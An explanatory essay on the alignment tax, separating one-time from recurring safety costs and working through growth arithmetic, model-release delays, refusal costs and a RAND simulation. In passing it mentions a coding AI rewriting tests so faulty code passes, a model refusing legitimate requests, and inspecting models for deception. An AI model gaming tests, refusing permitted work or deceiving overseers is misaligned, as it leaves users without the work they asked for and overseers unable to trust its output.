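# One-Time and Recurring Alignment Taxes: Which Safety Costs Compound Under Competition

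## What an alignment tax is and who competes

An alignment tax, or safety tax, is any extra cost of an aligned AI system compared with an otherwise similar system whose developer made no effort to align it. The cost can be money, research time, additional computing power or reduced capability. Some of it may be incurred once, before release, and some may recur every time anyone trains or uses the system. According to a common argument, an actor can tolerate a one-time delay, but even a small recurring cost will eventually leave that actor with almost no influence. Whether this is true depends on what the cost applies to and what the actors are competing for, and writers on the subject are often vague about both.

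### Alignment, training and inference

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, defines alignment as the propensity of an AI model or system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A system can be capable without being aligned. For example, a coding system that rewrites the tests so that its faulty code passes may have the skill to do what its user wants but lack the propensity to do it.

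Alignment also depends on whose intentions count. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's regardless of the effect on third parties, from social alignment, where the system takes account of everyone it affects. A system that writes excellent spam for a spammer is directly but not socially aligned. Discussions of the alignment tax mostly concern something close to direct alignment. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), for example, uses "intent alignment" to mean making a system try to do what we intend.

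Developers build these systems in stages. In pre-training, they feed a model enormous amounts of text, images or audio while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. "Training" covers both stages. Inference is the computation the finished model does each time it answers a question. A single answer costs very little compared with a training run, but a popular system produces many answers, and they have been getting more expensive. Reasoning systems, for instance, work through long intermediate steps before they reply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute (computing resources) during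 inference, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and longer pre-training.

Developers can add a safety measure at any of these points. They may remove dangerous material from the data before pre-training. They may also put a filter in front of the finished model that checks each question and blocks harmful ones for as long as the product is in use.

### What counts as part of the tax

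The entry for the term on LessWrong, an online forum that has long debated AI risk, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, because it covers developer time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, has divided the tax into three types. The LessWrong entry describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system loses all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no useful system. According to the entry, reality is probably somewhere in between.

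Both extremes are defined only by performance, which is odd because the same entry also counts developer time. An aligned system that matches its rival on every test but arrives two years later would have no performance tax, though its tax in time could be ruinous.

The tax can also be negative. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on building AI systems that follow the law, describes the tax as a set of technical, financial and procedural burdens. It adds that alignment might improve a system's performance, in which case "alignment subsidy" would be the better name. The paper leaves whether legal alignment helps or harms performance to be tested by experiment.

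Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly, for the capability a model loses when they train it to behave better. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured this loss in one small model of four billion parameters, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Performance on an extraction task stayed equivalent to within five points. The model lost little on a task involving JSON, a structured data format, but got much worse on a third task, labeled "router". One small model trained on synthetic preferences is thin evidence about the size of the tax elsewhere, but the variation across tasks is a reason to distrust any single figure for "the" alignment tax.

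### From added time to paying and reducing

*Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an early statement of the idea, argued that an advanced AI takes longer to develop if it is aligned, because alignment needs extra code and testing and because developers cannot do everything the fastest way. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, published the piece on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles, on 22 February 2017.

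The text, now on the Alignment Forum, compares two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. The careful project hurries where it can, but keeps its chance of success above 25%. The reckless project cuts every possible corner and ends with an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally need at least 50% more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is time spent on steps that have to follow one another, so hiring more people does not shorten it. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one needs at least three. If the reckless project takes six, the careful one needs at least eight, because two years is less than 50% of any time longer than four years.

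His support for this is mostly analogy. NASA has produced almost bug-free code for some projects at about 100 times the cost per line. Engineers check a space probe extraordinarily thoroughly before launch because nobody can correct it afterward. Surgeons would probably work faster if their patients were large plants and it were acceptable to kill a tenth of them. He also says that a careful team has to build whole extra modules, test for longer, approve changes more slowly and forgo some quick solutions. He admitted to some trouble imagining what objection anyone could have, and it is hard to disagree with him about the direction of the effect. But the 50% figure is a rule of thumb from ordinary engineering, and nobody had measured it for AI.

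His headline is about how long a project takes to finish, but several items on his list would keep adding costs long after that. If a human has to approve every major event, the whole system can move only as fast as that person. If developers build another AI to inspect the first, somebody has to keep running it. The 2017 page thus already included both one-time and recurring costs, but did not separate them.

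Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, discussed what to do about the tax. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists his Effective Altruism Global talk "Current work in AI alignment" under 3 April 2020. According to the LessWrong entry, he distinguished two approaches. The first is to pay the tax, which means that companies, governments and others involved are willing to bear the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The EA Forum entry mentions persuading actors one at a time and helping groups coordinate so that they can pay together. The second approach is to reduce the tax, either by advancing algorithms that researchers already know how to align or by finding ways to make existing algorithms easier to align.

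There is some evidence that an alignment tax can be greatly reduced, at least when the tax is lost performance. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried simple measures such as prompting to make language models helpful, honest and harmless. The benefits grew with model size, and large models did not lose performance. These were modest interventions on 2021 models, and the finding doesn't apply to development time, so Yudkowsky could also be right.

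The two approaches depend on each other, since a lower tax takes less willpower to accept. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* adds that even a working alignment method must have a small overhead in training cost or performance, because a huge variety of actors has to adopt it. One rich and conscientious laboratory may accept a tax that later imitators will not. How much willpower an actor needs also depends on what it stands to lose by accepting the tax, which varies with the kind of competition it faces.

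### Three contests

The most familiar competitors are firms that want customers. The tax makes a firm's product more expensive, weaker or later to market. A firm that loses customers makes fewer sales and less profit, and it closes if this goes on long enough. Economists use the term market selection for the process by which less profitable firms shrink or leave. Losses vary in size and are often reversible. A firm with a tenth of the market is still in business and may win customers back next year. Customers may pay part of the tax if they benefit from it. A company that buys a coding assistant wants one that does what its programmers ask, but it has much less reason to pay to protect strangers. A cost of social alignment therefore probably hurts a seller more than an equal cost of direct alignment.

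In a race between developers to reach some capability, only the arrival date matters. Suppose the first developer to build an AI that can do AI research by itself gains a lead that nobody else can close. Anyone who arrives later loses, whether by a week or by three years, and it makes no difference how cheaply their system would have run. Yudkowsky's two projects are in a race of this sort, so it was natural for him to measure the tax in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a milder version, in which the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management. It is unclear whether any real capability is as decisive as the example supposes. If none is, the race is just a contest for customers in which arriving early helps.

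The third contest is by far the longest. It is between people, institutions and perhaps AI systems that have different values and so want different things done with the world's resources. It doesn't depend on customers and has no finish line. An actor loses if its share of all resources shrinks over a very long time, and its say in what happens shrinks too. This can happen even if the actor gets richer every year, as long as others get richer faster.

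Much of the thinking about this contest starts from Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use a matching one to gain about as much flexible influence, meaning resources and power that they can decide how to use later. If that is true, having good values is not itself a disadvantage, and the people who hold them need only an AI that is both aligned and competitive.

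Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in the comments under the post. He argued that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do much worse than an ideal strategist, especially when unaligned AIs are around to exploit those mistakes. This disadvantage would be an alignment tax that comes from deference to the user rather than from extra work during development. Christiano replied that he had in mind what users would want on reflection, which includes gaining resources and staying in control of them, but the two did not settle the matter there.

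A bleaker picture comes from blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", which Beren Millidge discussed in his December 2025 keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego. Because AI systems can copy themselves very fast, competition among them might become Malthusian, with their numbers growing until each has barely enough to keep going. Under those conditions, any value that does not help its holder multiply tends to disappear.

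One organisation can be in all three contests at once, which is probably why people confuse them. A developer sells subscriptions, races for the next capability, and has founders with views about the far future. But a loss in one contest isn't necessarily a loss in another. An investor with equal stakes in a careful firm and a careless one may lose little when customers move between them, and her weight in the long contest hardly changes. A developer that reaches some capability a month late may keep its customers for decades.

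In any of these contests, a competitor's net disadvantage is the alignment tax minus whatever it gains from alignment. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems under selection, where humans can reward the aligned ones. Once those rewards cover the cost of alignment, selection favours full alignment. Without them, alignment's main remaining advantage is that humans may restore aligned systems after a shock, which helps little when shocks are rare. The share of aligned behaviour that is best for growth can be no larger than the probability of a shock divided by the cost of alignment, so a 2% probability and a 20% cost limit it to 10%. Both figures are per cycle of training and deployment, and according to a footnote, the bound changes with what one counts as a generation of AI. Although the model is stylised, any recurring cost quoted as a percentage similarly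 depends on the period or cycle over which it is measured.

### Two developers

In a hypothetical example, three developers have equal models. The first, the late developer, spends six extra months on safety work before its first release, but its model then costs nothing extra to run. The second, the 5% developer, releases immediately but uses 5% more compute on every answer, perhaps because a smaller model checks each one. The third is a competitor that releases immediately and uses no extra compute.

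One year after the competitor's release, the competitor and the 5% developer have been selling for twelve months and the late developer for six. On the same number of chips, the 5% developer has produced about 95 answers for every 100 of the competitor's. Fifty years after the release, the six-month delay amounts to 1% of the whole period, while the 5% developer, if nothing has changed, still produces about 5% fewer answers than the competitor.

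This tally leaves out nearly all the facts needed to tell which developer is worse off after one year, and which after fifty. Customers who signed up with the competitor during the six months may have stayed for good or returned within weeks. The competitor may have used its early revenue to build its next model sooner. The developer that lost 5% of its output may have cut its spending on new chips, or only what its owners took home, and the loss may have fallen below 5% by the second year.

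## Telling costs paid once from costs paid repeatedly

The late developer and the 5% developer are easy to tell apart, since one loses months before its first release and the other uses extra compute for every answer. Actual safety measures are often harder to sort. A company may spend a year inventing a training method, only to find that it fails on the next model. Or it may delay each release by three months, which seems minor each time but could eventually leave it years behind. Researchers have classified the costs of alignment in at least three ways, none of which sorts them by how often they recur.

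### Three classifications

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from his time at OpenAI, Jan Leike sorts costs by what the developer gives up. A performance tax is any ability the model loses through alignment. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, compute and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

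Two classifications from 2020 instead start from how a system compares with its competitors. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a post for the research group AI Impacts, separates performance, cost and date. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if developers can create it not much later than its rivals.

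Whether date, cost or performance matters most depends on the contest, and Kokotajlo imagines three futures to show this. In the first, an extremely fast takeoff, almost nothing matters except the date. In the second, the world economy speeds up over several decades and fills with billions of AI agents, so cost and performance matter most and the date hardly matters. In the third, a few powerful factions scheme against one another for almost ten years. Each needs the cleverest AI advisers it can get and can afford to overpay for them, so performance matters most. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that these futures are the most likely, but he suggests that a contest in which dates don't matter is probably an intense contest of cost and performance, because small differences then have time to outweigh luck.

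*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) uses only two categories. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training procedure without losing all of that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

One of the eleven proposals could fail on either count. In it, developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help. From time to time, a person working with an earlier version inspects the new one for deception. The method isn't training-competitive if no model is ever transparent enough to pass the inspection, and it isn't performance-competitive if the hardest jobs need flashes of insight that even a huge group of people consulting one another cannot reproduce.

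The categories overlap roughly like this:

| Cost | Leike | Kokotajlo | Hubinger | How often the developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an alignment method | Development | Cost | Training | Once, if the method keeps working |
| Extra compute in training | Development | Cost | Training | With each model |
| Waiting before release | Time to deployment | Date | Training | Once, or before each release |
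| Extra compute for each answer | Performance | Cost | Performance | With each use |
| Weaker answers | Performance | Performance | Performance | With each use |

Placing Hubinger in the fourth row is a judgement call. His definition of performance doesn't mention running costs, but a system that is too expensive to run would hardly do the jobs people want done. Kokotajlo's cost category covers both building and operating a system, so it combines a cost that a developer may pay only once with one that it pays millions of times a day.

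### Is training a one-time cost?

In an online discussion of Hubinger's proposals, one reader doubted that competitiveness in training was different from competitiveness in performance. More training usually produces a better model, so the same weakness could count as expensive training or as poor performance. One reply was that in most training setups the model eventually stops improving, however long it trains. Another was that training is a one-time cost and poor performance a recurring one, so expensive training is less of a problem than a weak product.

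By contrast, when Kokotajlo and Hubinger compared their categories, Kokotajlo said that operating costs would probably matter much less for control of the future than the costs of creating a system, such as training, data gathering and infrastructure.

The two claims are partly about different kinds of competition. Kokotajlo is right about a race to a decisive capability, where running costs hardly matter. But running costs should matter a great deal in his own example of an economy that AI agents take over gradually. The commenter's claim is weak for a different reason, because training is a one-time cost only for a single model. A developer that wants to keep up has to keep training new models, and if its method adds 10% to the cost of training, it pays that 10% each time.

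Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, made the contrast between training and inference more precise in October 2025, writing about reasoning models in general rather than safety. A developer can spread the cost of training a model over all the answers it sells, but it pays for inference again with each answer. By Ord's estimate, the extra training behind the first reasoning models added only about 1% to the total cost of training, but most of their headline gains needed about 30 times as much compute per answer. He also noted that leading developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them. This counts against Kokotajlo's expectation, at least in terms of money.

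How much a one-time alignment tax adds to the cost of each answer depends on how many answers the model produces. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model costs $1 billion and that an alignment method adds 10%, or $100 million. That is one cent per answer if the model produces 10 billion answers, and a tenth of a cent if it produces 100 billion. Suppose the developer could instead check each answer after the model writes it, at a tenth of a cent per check. Checking would cost $10 million for 10 billion answers, $100 million for 100 billion, and $1 billion for a trillion. Checking may therefore be the better choice for a small seller, and the training method the better choice for a large one. A cost paid once per model also weighs most heavily on developers with few customers, who may be less able to afford it than a dominant firm.

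Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, agrees that inference costs come with each use but doubts that the burden will last, because the price of reaching any given level of capability falls rapidly. This is a reasonable answer to Ord, but it helps less with an alignment tax, which depends on the cost difference from a competitor whose prices are also falling. If a safety measure adds 5% to the compute for each answer and the price of compute falls by 90% for everybody, the developer using the measure still pays 5% more per answer than a competitor without it. Falling prices would help more if a checking model of fixed quality were good enough, because it would keep getting cheaper while the competitor would probably keep spending its savings on larger models and longer reasoning.

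### Leike's arithmetic

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax in inference compute. Suppose alignment reduces a model's performance on some task from Z to Z′. The developer can often make up the difference by using more compute on each answer. If it takes T% more compute to get back to Z, the tax is T%. This measures lost quality and higher running costs in the same unit, which can be converted into money using the price of compute.

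Leike's first example is best-of-2 sampling, in which the model writes two answers to every question and the developer keeps the better one. This doubles the model's work, so the tax is 100%. In his second example, the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and he multiplies 4 by 10% to get a 40% tax.

The second figure should be 30%. Over 100 tasks, the model writes one answer for each of 90 tasks and four for each of the other 10, which makes 130 answers instead of 100. Leike's 40% includes the ten answers that the model would have written anyway. If he had counted the same way in the first example, best-of-2 would have been a 200% tax.

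Even 30% is right only if all tasks are the same size, and tasks that need four attempts are probably harder than average. If each attempt at them takes twice as much compute as an ordinary answer, the 100 tasks take 110 units without the extra attempts and 170 with them, a tax of about 55%. Choosing the best answer adds to that.

How much a loss of performance matters also depends on the kind of competition. In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, Paul Christiano said he usually combines cost and performance into a single measure, such as being competitive with X% overhead. Kokotajlo replied that X would vary tremendously. He suggested, using made-up numbers, that doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter when AI agents gradually take over an economy, but as much as cutting it to a hundredth when factions are fighting over the future. A T% tax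 therefore measures the cost of restoring lost performance, not how much an actor suffers if that performance is not restored.

Leike's other calculation is about AI systems that do alignment research. They have alignment taxes as well, but they aren't competing for customers, so he thinks they could tolerate a much higher performance tax than a commercial product. Suppose that every new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work, and that without any tax the compute for this work would cost 1% as much as developing the new system. A 1,000% tax adds ten times the original amount, so the work now costs 11%. For a system that costs $1 billion to develop, the bill rises from $10 million to $110 million. (As a share of everything the developer then spends, this is about 10%.)

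He concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. A tenfold tax does look bearable here, but a hundredfold tax is much harder to accept, because a hundred times 1% equals the full cost of developing the new system.

The 11% is also a cost per generation, and Leike recognizes that it might not stay at 11%. Each system does the alignment work for its successor, so if the successor has a higher performance tax, aligning the generation after it will cost more. Suppose the tax starts at 1,000% and doubles each generation. The alignment cost then rises from 11% of a system's development cost to 21%, 41%, 81% and, in the fifth generation, 161%. With a constant tax, it would stay at 11%.

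Leike also considers the possibility that researchers need to find only one solution, which then works for all later systems, however capable. The whole cost of finding it would then be a one-time cost. He uses X for that cost, including the tax, and Y for the amount humanity can raise in time, and all that matters is that Y is larger than X. He adds that the tax makes little difference unless the cost before tax is very close to Y. This is true of small taxes but not of the enormous ones he had just discussed. With a 1,000% tax, a solution that would have cost a tenth of Y costs 110% of Y, which is more than humanity can raise.

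### Four cases

For an actor in competition, it helps to separate four cases:

- The actor pays once. It finds a method that keeps working, or it releases its first system late and loses no further time afterwards.
- The actor pays with each model generation, for example for extra training compute or a new round of human ratings.
- The actor pays with each use, in compute or in worse answers.
- The actor grows more slowly, because the cost takes away resources that it would have used to gain more resources.

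The fourth case overlaps with the other three because it describes how a cost affects the actor, whereas they describe when the actor incurs it. A 5% cost on every answer is a level cost if the actor produces 5% less than it otherwise would but still expands as fast as its competitor, so the percentage gap between them stays constant. The same 5% is a growth cost if the actor covers it by buying fewer chips each year, which keeps widening the gap. A cost incurred with each new model can also be of either kind.

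Developers can often exchange one kind of cost for the other. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that developing it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. But people who compared answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers preferred, on average, an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The smaller model is far cheaper to run, so OpenAI spent money on alignment during development and saved money with each use. The training also made InstructGPT worse at some question-answering and translation tests, but OpenAI's researchers mostly corrected this by mixing in pre-training data. Here too, a change to the training avoided a loss that would have recurred with use.

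### A method that stops working

Research on an alignment method is a one-time cost only if the method keeps working as models become more capable. InstructGPT's method relies on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Leike expects this to fail once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate, and he thinks developers will then need AI systems to help with the evaluation. He wrote that the infrastructure for this was still under development. If each large advance in capability makes the previous method inadequate, research becomes a recurring cost for each generation of models.

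Leike says that most of InstructGPT's development cost did not depend on the size of the model. If a later model costs ten times as much and needs no more alignment work, alignment's share of the cost falls from 5–20% to 0.5–2%. He suspects that the opposite happens in practice, because a developer that spends more on a model has reason to assign a larger team to align it. But the size of the team is partly a choice, so it doesn't by itself show that alignment has become harder. To judge that, an outside observer would want to know how much work a developer needs to reach the same standard on each new model, and Leike's figures cover only one model.

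### A delay before every release

Suppose a competitor releases a new model every 12 months, while a careful developer needs an extra three months to align each model it builds. How far the careful developer falls behind depends on what else it can do during those three months.

If a developer can start on the next model while it is still aligning the current one, each release is three months late. If it needs the aligned model to help build the next one, it has to wait, and each cycle takes 15 months instead of 12.

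| Release | Competitor | Careful developer, overlapping work | Careful developer, waiting each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 15 |
| Second | Month 24 | Month 27 | Month 30 |
| Third | Month 36 | Month 39 | Month 45 |
| Fourth | Month 48 | Month 51 | Month 60 |

If the developer works on its next model during each delay, it stays three months behind. Every release is late, but its resources would follow the same path as if it had started three months late. If it instead waits until each delay is over to start the next model, it is a year behind by the fourth release, and after 20 years it has released 16 models to the competitor's 20. When the speed of progress depends on the models themselves, waiting is a growth cost, even though each delay lasts only three months.

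The careful developer could keep the lag at three months by using the model inside the company before it has finished aligning it. But it would then be building its next system with help from a model it does not yet trust, which the delay was partly meant to prevent. It could also recover some of the lost time by learning from what the competitor publishes or buying access to the competitor's model. The lag therefore grows without limit only if the developer cannot copy much from the competitor.

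Repeated delays may also get shorter. According to Leike, OpenAI took about nine months with GPT-3 to collect prompts and demonstrations, train on them, gather comparisons and evaluate the result. By the time he wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model in less than three months because it could reuse data and code. If each delay were a third as long as the one before, they would total no more than 13.5 months, however many models the company built. Leike warns against extending the trend, since old methods will eventually stop working on more capable models and new methods will need new infrastructure.

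### A permanent cap on capability

A developer might decide never to build a system above some level of capability. It is hard to say when this will put the developer at a disadvantage. The decision may do no harm for years, as long as a competitor's systems stay below that level. Once they pass it, the developer loses something each time its own system is used, and it loses more as the competitor improves.

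Leike's measure doesn't work well for a capped model. Restoring a small loss of performance may take 10% more compute and restoring a larger one 100%, but if no amount of compute lets the capped model match the competitor's performance, T has no finite value. Even then, the actor doesn't necessarily lose everything. With a cap on composing music, it loses the customers who want music, but a cap on designing better chips or doing AI research is far more likely to slow its growth, because those abilities help produce more resources. If the competitor's progress levels off, the gap stops widening and the cap becomes a constant disadvantage.

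Kokotajlo makes a related point about impact regularisation, which means designing AI systems to avoid large effects on the world. He suspects that such systems would do very badly as advisers to world leaders, because an adviser with no impact is useless. He thinks they might compete perfectly well in a gradually growing economy full of ordinary jobs. So the same restriction could put a system at anything from a slight to a disabling disadvantage, depending on what its owner needs it to do.

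### Refusals

A refusal is a cost per use, but the average refusal rate describes that cost poorly. Suppose a model refuses 2% of legitimate requests. If those refusals were spread evenly over all customers, they would be a nuisance. If they fall mostly on companies that test computer security, the model may be almost worthless to those companies, and other customers won't notice a problem. Using extra compute to retry the request doesn't help either, because a model that declines a request on principle will probably decline it every time.

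Leike counts refusals of legitimate requests as a performance tax and notes that the InstructGPT comparison leaves out the effect of content restrictions. His market example is the image generator DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with more cautious safety measures than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. These measures interfered with some legitimate uses. The rivals became more widely used, but Leike says this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

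Refusals are also among the easier alignment taxes to reverse. A developer that finds its filter too strict can loosen it without retraining the model from scratch, and it then stops losing answers. The customers it has already lost won't necessarily return. Leike thinks customers can switch especially easily between models sold through a programming interface. This makes even a 10% performance tax dangerous for a seller, but it should also make customers easier to win back once the tax is gone.

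## How delays and recurring costs change shares of a growing economy

A developer that loosens an overly strict filter may win its customers back, but missed growth is harder to recover. The resources it failed to gain would have earned returns, so the loss can continue to affect the developer long after the safety measure stops slowing it down. Whether the loss stays the same, grows or disappears depends on what the developer gives up and how its competitor grows in the meantime.

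The formulas below, and the worked examples without a cited source, are arithmetic from stated assumptions. They are not forecasts, and nobody has fitted them to data from AI companies. "Resources" means anything an actor can reinvest to get more, such as chips, money or power stations. "Relative size" means the resources of the actor bearing the alignment tax divided by its competitor's, so 0.5 means that it has half as much as the competitor.

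### A delay under steady growth

Suppose the competitor's resources double every T years. Starting from 1, they reach 2^(t/T) after t years. An actor that starts D years later and then grows in the same way has 2^((t-D)/T). Dividing the second amount by the first gives

relative size = 2^(-D/T)

The ratio doesn't depend on the time t, so the proportional loss is permanent but never gets worse. The gap in dollars keeps growing because both amounts grow.

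The important quantity is the length of the delay compared with the doubling time. For the late developer and its six-month delay, the result could be almost anything:

| Competitor's doubling time | Relative size after a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.99 |
| 2 years | 0.84 |
| 1 year | 0.71 |
| 1 month | 0.02 |

The growth rate in the first row is close to that of national economies in recent years, and at that rate nobody would notice the delay. In the last row, the late developer ends up with one sixty-fourth of the competitor's resources.

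The formula assumes that the actor's resources do not grow during the delay. A developer with older products to sell loses less. If it keeps growing at half its usual rate for the six months, it falls behind only as much as it would have by not growing at all for three months.

### A cost that slows growth

Now suppose that the actor starts on time but has a growth cost of c, meaning that its growth rate is lower than the competitor's by the fraction c. While the competitor doubles N times, the actor doubles only (1-c)N times. Therefore

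relative size = 2^(-cN)

and relative size halves every 1/c doublings. That takes 100 doublings with a 1% growth cost, 20 with a 5% cost and 10 with a 10% cost.

The growth cost is a percentage of the growth rate, which is easy to confuse with percentage points. If the competitor grows by 5% a year, an actor with a 1% growth cost grows by 4.95%. An actor that loses a whole percentage point grows by 4%, so its growth cost is 20%, and its size relative to the competitor halves every five times the competitor doubles.

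A delay and a growth cost do equal damage when cN = D/T. If the competitor doubles every two years, a one-year delay loses half a doubling and leaves a relative size of 0.71. A 5% growth cost does the same damage after 10 doublings, or 20 years, and more after that. A 1% growth cost takes 50 doublings, or a century, to match the delay.

A level cost has the same kind of effect as a one-time delay, even though it recurs forever. A 5% level cost keeps the actor's relative size at 0.95 after one doubling and after a hundred. With a two-year doubling time, a single delay of about eight weeks would have the same effect. A recurring cost therefore compounds only if it keeps reducing growth.

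### Where the money comes from

Whether a cost reduces growth depends on what the actor would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose a developer owns chips worth $100 million. The chips earn $15 million a year after running costs, a gross return of 15%, and the developer spends all of it on new chips. That same year, $10 million worth of old chips wear out or become obsolete, which is depreciation of 10%. The developer ends the year with chips worth $105 million, growth of 5%.

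A safety measure that takes 1% of the developer's $15 million in earnings costs $150,000. The developer still has to replace $10 million worth of chips, so the $150,000 comes out of the $5 million by which it would have grown, which is 3% of its growth. In general, the share of growth lost is the share of reinvested earnings taken, multiplied by the gross return and divided by the net return. Here the multiplier is 15/5 = 3. The faster equipment becomes obsolete, the larger the multiplier. At 14% depreciation it would be 15, and the same measure would remove 15% of growth.

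The 5% developer looks much worse off under these assumptions. It gets about 4.8% fewer answers from the same chips. If its earnings fall in proportion, from $15 million to about $14.3 million, its growth rate falls by one seventh, from 5% to 4.3%, and its relative size halves every seven doublings.

But few companies reinvest everything they earn. Suppose the chips earn $25 million, the owners spend $10 million of it on themselves, and the developer reinvests the other $15 million. A 1% cost is now $250,000. If the owners accept $250,000 less, the developer still reinvests $15 million and grows by 5%, however long this continues. If the owners insist on their $10 million, the developer reinvests $14.75 million and grows by 4.75%, which is a growth cost of 5%.

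An actor that cares about its long-run influence therefore has good reason to pay for safety by cutting its consumption. It can do this only while it has consumption to cut, and in the Malthusian competition Scott Alexander describes, it would have none. Competitors can also differ in how much they consume. If a competitor's owners consume half of its earnings, a careful actor with frugal owners could pay a sizeable safety tax and still grow faster.

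### A simulation with and without AI agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), published by the American research organization RAND, estimates how much one very large restriction on AI might reduce growth. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only helps human workers and researchers, with an "Agent World", where AI systems can also work by themselves and companies can create more of them by buying more computing power. A country that banned autonomous agents for safety would be choosing something like Tool World, which is a far bigger sacrifice than most safety measures would require.

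Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. For example, an AI agent matches the output of one human worker in some runs and of ten in others, and investment in computing hardware ranges from 0.3% to 10% of GDP. On average, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. The report describes this as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times in different places.

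Growth of 5.8% a year multiplies an economy by about 3.1 over 20 years, and growth of 2.0% by about 1.5, so the 3.8-point difference alone would make Agent World only about 2.1 times as large. The rest of the gap probably comes from averaging over very unequal runs. Suppose there were only two runs, one with no difference in growth and one with a difference of 7.6 points. The average difference would still be 3.8 points, but Agent World would be equal in size in one run and 4.2 times as large in the other, or 2.6 times as large on average. In a few of the actual runs, Agent World ends up larger by several orders of magnitude, which greatly raises the average. The median difference in growth is 2.6 points, which over 20 years makes Agent World only about 1.7 times as large.

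At the average rates, confining AI to tools cuts the growth rate by about 65%. This only halves the economy's size relative to Agent World by 2045, because Agent World doubles just 1.6 times in those 20 years, which leaves little growth to cut.

The simulation doesn't include a safety overhead, but its equations can show why the same overhead might be a level cost in one world and a growth cost in the other. In Tool World, the number of workers depends on the human population, and each addition to a worker's equipment raises output by less than the last. If this economy permanently loses 5% of its output, it invests less and ends up with less equipment than it would have had, but the smaller stock also needs less replacement. The model assumes that a 1% increase in equipment raises output by 0.35%, so output eventually settles about 7.6% below its old path and then grows at the old rate.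 In Agent World, the economy uses output to buy computing power, which runs more agents, which produce more output. Losing 5% of output there means fewer new agents every year, so growth slows.

The advantage of Agent World also varied with the share of research done by agents. When agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth was only slightly faster than in Tool World. When they made up at least 90%, the advantage by 2045 was much larger, though the report gives it as more than 15 points in one place, 25 or more in another and more than 30 in a third. Sytsma didn't vary the agents' share directly, and runs with many AI researchers also tended to have cheap agents or high investment, either of which would have raised growth anyway. The results therefore don't show that a developer would lose nearly all of that advantage by keeping humans in half of its research jobs.

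The report also estimates the cost of a one-time delay. It does this by valuing the reverse case, in which the first year that agents can multiply themselves, and everything after it, comes one year earlier. The median estimate is 60% of one year's GDP, counting only output up to 2045 and discounting future output by 8% a year. The 5th to 95th percentile range is 20% to 380%. For a very risk-averse planner, staying in Tool World throughout would be as good as Agent World if it brought other benefits worth 1.2 times annual GDP. Sytsma calculates that a 24-month delay would cost the same amount, at about 5% of GDP per month.

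The loss from the permanent restriction looks small in this comparison partly because the simulation stops in 2045. If the difference in growth continued afterward, the benefits of Tool World would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times annual GDP to justify the restriction. All these figures also measure lost output, while an actor in a long contest cares about its share of the economy. The model can't show how a careful country would fare against a careless one, because it has a single economy without rivals or trade and assumes that agents are already safe.

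### An overhead when prices are falling

If a safety measure adds 10% to the price of an answer, the careful developer can sell at today's price once costs have fallen far enough to cancel the 10%. When prices fall exponentially, this always takes the same length of time. If they halve every H years, an overhead of fraction f puts the developer behind by

lag = H × log2(1+f)

where log2 is the number of doublings needed to reach the number in brackets. Sytsma assumes that computing hardware gets 15% cheaper each year, which means that its price halves about every 4.3 years. At this rate, a 5% overhead is a lag of a little under four months and a 10% overhead a lag of seven. Best-of-2 sampling, with its overhead of 100%, is a lag of 4.3 years. If prices instead fell tenfold each year, a 10% overhead would be a lag of only about two weeks.

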